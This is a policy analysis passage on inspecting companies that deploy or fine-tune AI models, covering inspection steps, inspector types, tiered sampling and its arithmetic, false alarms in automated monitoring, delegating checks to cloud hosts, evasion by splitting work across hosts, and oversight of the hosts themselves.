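Suspensions and appeals start with an alert, but a deployer that has switched off its safety classifier or a fine-tuner that skipped its safety tests may never produce one. An *inspection* looks for such problems even when there has been no alert. Inspecting one company is fairly straightforward, but the number of deployers can grow much faster than any team of inspectors, as it did on Microsoft's Azure in 2023.

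### What an inspector would examine

An inspector visiting the company that makes the lawyer's contract application first needs a list of every model the company runs, with each model's version and host. The company can supply this list, but it might leave something out. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to obtain a full inventory of the models a company has developed or modified, including fine-tuned ones, and to compare it with training logs and deployment records. The alliance, an industry group that publishes security standards, wrote this for companies that supply models to others, but the same check works on a deployer. If the company's cloud bill shows a model that is missing from its list, the inspector should examine that model first.

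The inspector next checks which safeguard classifiers are on, how strict they are and who can change these settings. The settings on the day of the visit are weak evidence, because a company that knew about the inspection could have restored them the night before. The inspector therefore needs the log of past changes. Where the hardware supports attestation, the inspector can check the running software remotely with little effort and spend the visit on other things.

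The inspector then sends test prompts to the live system, preferably from an account that looks like any other customer's. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes audits for the leading AI developers, with test environments in which the audited company can't watch or influence the tests. In the stricter audits, the auditors also confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use. A few hundred prompts would probably expose a missing filter, though not a rare failure.

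A sample of records shows how the system behaved before the inspector arrived. The inspector has to choose the sample, because the company could pick flattering examples. Since the records may include clients' contracts, it makes sense to start with log entries that leave out the text of conversations. If some conversations need reading, Brundage and colleagues suggest using a *clean team*, an arrangement from company mergers in which members may see confidential material but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. There may be no saved conversations to read if the system runs under zero data retention.

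The inspector reviews past incidents last, picking several alerts and following each one from the first warning to the fix. The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors check how quickly a company fixed its problems and whether an independent party verified the fixes. A company with thousands of users and no recorded incidents deserves more questions, because it may not be looking for incidents.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an inspection's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, and want them to lapse automatically when their main assumptions stop being true. For the contract application, a new base model, more fine-tuning or a move to another host should each trigger at least a short recheck.

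### Who should inspect

Four kinds of organisation could do this work.

| Inspector | Access | Expertise | Cost | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What the contract allows | Knows the model best | Manageable for large customers, but hard to extend to resellers' customers | Sells to the deployer and may compete with it |
| Host | Accounts, settings and usage, and often the text | Knows its own platform, but less about the model | Low per customer, because software does much of the work | Earns more when customers use more |
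| Independent auditor | What the deployer or a contract allows | Can hire specialists for each job | High per inspection | The audited company often pays |
| Government body | What the law compels | Often short of specialists | Taxes or fees | May be a deployer itself, or want the data for other purposes |

Some parts of an inspection system already exist, but none amounts to routine inspection of the businesses that deploy other companies' models. Hosts run automated monitoring, and AWS requires customers to investigate abuse reports. Anthropic's 2024 terms let it request information from customers, which is much less than examining their systems. Independent auditors have reviewed a few developers. Brundage and colleagues count a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by METR, an evaluation group, among the first to meet their lowest standard. They found that, as of December 2025, most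 outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and few examined a company's wider controls. British and American government institutes test some models before release, and the EU's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose models. The larger schemes below are proposals.

Cost limits how thorough an inspection can be. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that an audit at their lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and take a few weeks to a few months. Such an audit would rely heavily on the company's own statements, so it could reveal an obvious fault but not a gap between the company's documents and its practice. At the next level, auditors collect their own evidence over several months, which might cost $1 million or more. They could detect carelessness, but might still miss a problem that lay in a system they didn't sample or that the company had hidden for a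 long time.

Those prices are for frontier developers, and inspecting a contract application should cost far less. But even at an assumed $20,000 each, inspecting 50,000 deployers once would cost $1 billion.

Auditors have a conflict of interest if they depend financially on the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. They want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies. In the stricter audits they propose, someone other than the audited company must pay. A host could apply this to deployers by charging all high-risk customers the same fee and assigning the auditors itself, so that customers couldn't choose a lenient one.

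Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under government supervision, as in financial auditing. They argue that governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists, and that dividing the work keeps one institution from holding too much power over AI. The argument about specialists is strong for a frontier developer with secret training methods but weaker for most deployers, where an inspector mainly has to check whether a classifier is on and whether anybody answered the last alert. A government could train people to do that, though specialists would be more useful at companies that fine-tune models or have looser limits on cybersecurity work. The argument about power is at least as strong for deployers, because the inspectors would see the confidential work of thousands of ordinary businesses.

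### Why inspecting everyone fails

Suppose there are 50,000 deployers and enough inspectors for 500 visits a year. If the inspectors choose at random, each deployer has a 1% chance of a visit in any year. A company that breaks the rules continuously has a 95% chance (0.99⁵) of escaping detection for five years, even if every inspection detects every violation. To have a 50% chance of catching it in that time, the inspectors would need to visit about 13% of deployers a year, or nearly 6,500. If the number of deployers doubled and the number of visits stayed the same, the company's chance of escaping detection for five years would rise to 97.5%.

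The inspectors can use the same 500 visits differently by dividing deployers into tiers.

| Tier | Deployers | Inspections a year | Chance of a visit each year | Chance of escaping for five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 200 | 200 | 100% | 0% |
| Medium risk | 2,000 | 200 | 10% | 59% |
| Everyone else | 47,800 | 100 | 0.2% | 99% |

How much tiering helps depends on how violators are spread across the tiers. Suppose there are 200 violators: 20 in the high-risk tier, 60 in the middle tier and 120 in the lowest. Random inspection would find about two a year. In its first year, the tiered plan would find all 20 in the top tier and about six in the middle. It would find one in the lowest tier only about once every four years. If violations were equally common in all three tiers, the tiered plan would also find only about two violators a year, but it might still prevent more harm than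 random inspection if violations by high-risk deployers do more damage.

The inspectors should draw the medium-risk names afresh each year. Under a fixed ten-year rota, a company that had just passed an inspection would know the next one was nearly ten years away.

The 100 visits in the lowest tier let the inspectors make a crude estimate of how many violators they are missing. If all 100 companies passed, the 95% upper bound on the share of the tier breaking the rules would be about 3%, or about 1,400 companies. Five consecutive clean years would lower that bound to about 285 companies, provided the violation rate stayed the same over that period.

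*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for cloud companies to help governments regulate AI, similarly suggests spot checks for less risky activities and continuous monitoring for riskier ones. It compares this approach to selective tax audits. Williams and colleagues also doubt that one set of rules can suit all the companies that modify AI models, because they vary so much.

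### What should set the tiers

For AI systems in use, Heim and colleagues suggest looking at the scale of deployment, whether the system uses customer data such as voices or images, whether it can reach the internet or control physical equipment, and how much it does without supervision. A history of breaking rules could also justify closer inspection.

Scale is the easiest of these to measure, but larger deployers are not always more dangerous. A contract application with 100,000 users may be less dangerous than a security firm with twelve employees whose model has looser limits on hacking. The tiers should therefore also reflect which model a company uses and what exemptions it has. A company that controls the weights on its own machines belongs in a higher tier than one that uses the same model through a host, because nobody else can check its safeguards between visits.

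Assigning tiers requires knowing who the deployers are. Stein and Dunlop point out that governments mostly don't know whether bodies such as courts and utility companies are using AI. Competition authorities can request information about which companies use which models, but they can do so mainly during merger investigations. Stein and Dunlop compare this with payments, where credit card companies continuously send anonymised data to Britain's Office for National Statistics. Hosts could send a regulator similar figures on how many customers in each industry use each model. The regulator could then see where risky uses are concentrated, though it would need names to arrange inspections.

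Mistakes are likely if a tier depends on what a company says about itself. For example, a business might describe its product as a customer-service assistant in January and let it issue refunds in March. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends that policies specify which changes trigger a new audit, including retraining and a change in how people use the model. A host could detect some changes automatically, such as a customer connecting a model to new tools.

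Misclassification does more damage in a tiered plan than the average figures suggest. If a high-risk deployer ends up in the lowest tier by mistake, its annual chance of an inspection falls from 100% to 0.2%, about a fifth of its chance under random selection. If 20 high-risk deployers are misplaced this way, inspectors would expect to inspect one of them about once every 24 years.

Some companies will also try to get into a lower tier. If the top tier begins at 10,000 users, a business with 12,000 could split its product between two subsidiaries. A regulator could publish the factors it uses without the exact cut-offs, but honest companies would then find it harder to predict their tier. Counting related companies' users together seems fairer.

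Scores based on past violations can also be misleading, because companies that inspectors visit often will have more recorded violations than companies they never visit. Inspectors could then keep returning to the same companies. The random visits in the lowest tier help to correct this. If inspectors find several violators of the same kind on these visits, such as fine-tuners in one industry, the regulator can move that whole group up a tier.

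### False alarms among a million accounts

Because inspectors can reach so few companies, software has to do most of the routine checking. But when it checks a large number of accounts and few of them are misusing a model, most of its alerts can be false. Suppose a host has 1,000,000 accounts, and 100 of them are misusing a model. If its software detects 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it produces 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real.

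The table shows the effect of reducing the false alarm rate, assuming that the alerts are from one week, each alert takes half an hour to review, and each reviewer works 40 hours a week.

| False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% | about 126 |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% | about 14 |
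| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% | 2 or 3 |

Software that raises fewer false alarms usually misses more real misuse. Suppose that reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.01% lowers the detection rate from 90% to 60%, and that the host's staff can review 500 alerts a week. With the original software, they could review only 500 of about 10,000 alerts and would find four or five misusers. With the stricter version, they could review all 160 alerts and find 60. The host would therefore catch far more misusers with the stricter version, even though that version flags fewer of them, because the number of reviewers limits how many alerts the host can check.

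Another way to reach 0.01% is to run two checks, each with a false alarm rate of 1%, and send reviewers only the accounts that fail both. If each check detects 90% of misusers, the two together detect 81%. These figures hold only if the checks make unrelated mistakes. A legitimate security firm could easily fail both if they both read its prompts, because those prompts look like an attacker's to any software. The second check needs to use different information. For example, Snowflake's detector stopped raising false alarms about security staff once it checked which tests they had permission to run.

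A host can also use its most sensitive software only where misuse is more common. Suppose 10,000 of the million accounts connect through known relays, and 50 of the 100 misusers are among them. The original software would raise about 45 true alerts and 100 false ones in this group. As with tiered inspection, the drawback is that the host would have to use less sensitive software on the other 990,000 accounts, so a misuser who avoided relays would be more likely to go unnoticed.

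### Delegating inspection to hosts

Most deployers rent machines or buy access to models from a few cloud companies. If a government can get those companies to check their customers, it doesn't need to inspect all 50,000 deployers itself.

Heim and colleagues see four roles for cloud companies: protecting models from theft, keeping records of who uses computing power, verifying what customers do with it, and cutting off those who break the rules. The US government began to give cloud companies such duties in 2023 with an executive order that required them to report foreign customers who trained very large AI models, but it has since revoked the order.

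Heim and colleagues focused mainly on companies that rent out machines for frontier AI. They left out services that offer ready-made models, such as Bedrock, though they thought their approach could help there too. Hosts of ready-made models can inspect more. On Bedrock, AWS operates the model and can see the settings and the text. A company that only rents out machines sees how many processors a customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network traffic the work requires. From this it can probably tell whether the customer is training a large model or running one for many users. Without access to the customer's code or data, the company can't tell which model it is or whether the safeguards are on, although confidential computing might eventually let the customer prove these things.

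Ansari makes the best case for using hosts. His September 2026 survey rated how useful twenty mechanisms would be in four settings. Ten of them could be a main tool of control for cloud platforms, compared with seven for national regulators, five for international agreements and one for an industry that regulates itself. Platforms scored highest because they measure every request, know which account sent it and can block it immediately.

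But Ansari also rated the same mechanisms against a dishonest deployer at three levels of ability, which gave 60 ratings. Only 11 were "adequate", nine of them for the least capable deployers and two for the middle level. A deployer with enough skill and money can run a model on its own machines, where the platform's controls don't apply. Delegating to hosts should therefore work well for finding careless companies but much less well for finding determined ones.

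A regulator would also have to specify what it wants hosts to check. Ansari points out that filters on a model's answers work differently on each platform. AWS sells a filter that customers can configure, while OpenAI offers a free moderation service that the customer's software has to call separately. If a rule required only that a filter be available, a customer of either company could comply without filtering anything. The host would have to confirm that the model's answers pass through the filter.

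### Hosts' interests and customers' privacy

A host loses revenue when it suspends a customer, and it may also lose honest customers if its inspections are more burdensome than a rival's. A rule that applies to all hosts reduces this problem. A developer that keeps its weights private could also reduce it, because the developer decides which hosts may offer its model and could require the same inspections from each.

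Heim and colleagues are particularly worried about hosts with close ties to an AI developer, such as Amazon with Anthropic, or companies that are both, such as Google. They see "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" about how the developer trains its models, because both sides gain from rapid progress. A similar problem could arise with deployers if a host and a developer both earned money from a large customer that broke the rules.

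Amazon's conduct in June 2026 is some evidence against this. Its report on how to bypass Fable's safeguards led to the withdrawal of a model its own cloud business was selling. But Amazon also sells competing models, and one case can't show how it would treat a large customer.

Heim and colleagues call balancing privacy against risk reduction a critical challenge. They argue that focusing on a few large companies makes this simpler, because privacy laws such as the GDPR mainly protect individuals. That advantage doesn't apply to deployers, whose requests may contain a patient's symptoms or a client's contract. Ansari argues that monitoring individual requests is legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting, and that the law on it is underdeveloped.

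Customers also have reason to worry about what a government would do with the records. Heim and colleagues note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to provide access to at least 42,000 accounts. If governments required hosts to keep detailed inspection files, similar orders might cover those files.

A host could reduce the risk by withholding the text and sending the regulator only figures, such as the share of requests that passed through a classifier and how quickly each customer answered alerts. Heim and colleagues propose that cloud companies report details to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. But the regulator would then depend on the host to recognise a violation and admit to it.

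### Customers who leave or spread their work

A deployer that wants to avoid inspections can move to a host that doesn't carry them out, or divide its work among several hosts so that none sees enough to put it in a high tier. Banks face a similar problem when criminals split large payments into small ones.

Heim and colleagues argue convincingly that a company would struggle to avoid regulation of training by splitting the work among computing providers. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much computing power as the last. If regulation begins just above the current level, a company would have to spread its training over more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each, which would be slow, expensive and hard to hide.

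This answer doesn't work for deployment, because each request is separate. A business with 12,000 users could split them equally among three hosts with little loss of speed. If the high-risk tier begins at 10,000 users, each host would see only 4,000 and place the business in a lower tier. To prevent this, the hosts would have to report each customer to a common register under the same identifier, such as its company registration number. The register would reveal which businesses use which cloud companies, so the hosts would probably want an independent body to run it.

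A customer can also move to another country, and some countries may offer light regulation to attract business, much as Ireland has with low corporate taxes. Heim and colleagues look to the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. Ansari makes the same comparison and believes that financial monitoring has kept working despite evasion only because countries built bodies to coordinate it, which took about thirty years. For AI, Heim and colleagues consider a club of countries that would sell advanced chips only to places with adequate oversight. They warn that this could hurt the US chip industry and that it depends on the club keeping its lead in chips.

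Some deployers will leave the cloud altogether and run downloaded models on their own machines, where no host can inspect them. If strict inspections by hosts push risky customers to do this, violations on the major platforms could fall while the total stays the same. To detect this, a regulator would need to watch for customers who leave a host soon after the host schedules an inspection, and consider inspecting them itself.

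### Checking the hosts

The inspectors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues treat the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as a warning against letting companies certify themselves, because commercial pressure overrode safety concerns. A host that inspects its own paying customers has some of the same reasons to be lenient, though its position is not quite the same as Boeing's.

Re-examining a small sample of the customers a host has passed can show whether the host is missing faults. Suppose a host passes 500 customers in a year, 40 of which should have failed. If a government inspector re-examines 25 of the 500 at random, there is about an 88% chance that the sample includes at least one of the 40. The inspector could also open a few accounts with an obvious fault, such as a disabled classifier, and check whether the host finds it. This would test the host's work without exposing any real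 customer's data.

Heim and colleagues propose spot checks on cloud companies, legal protection for employees who report violations, and possibly a licence that a cloud company could lose. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body, with standards approved by the government, that could withdraw a private auditor's accreditation. The same body could oversee hosts' inspection staff, so that hosts and outside auditors would apply the same test to the same kind of deployer.

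However, penalties could make hosts hide their mistakes. Ansari recommends following aviation, which separates the reporting of safety problems from legal liability and keeps airlines, regulators and accident investigators apart. Stein and Dunlop add that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. Under a rule that combined these ideas, a host that admitted to missing a faulty deployer would have to recheck similar customers by a fixed date, but nobody could use the admission against it in court. Victims would then find it harder to get compensation, so the protection should cover only honest mistakes that the host reports promptly.
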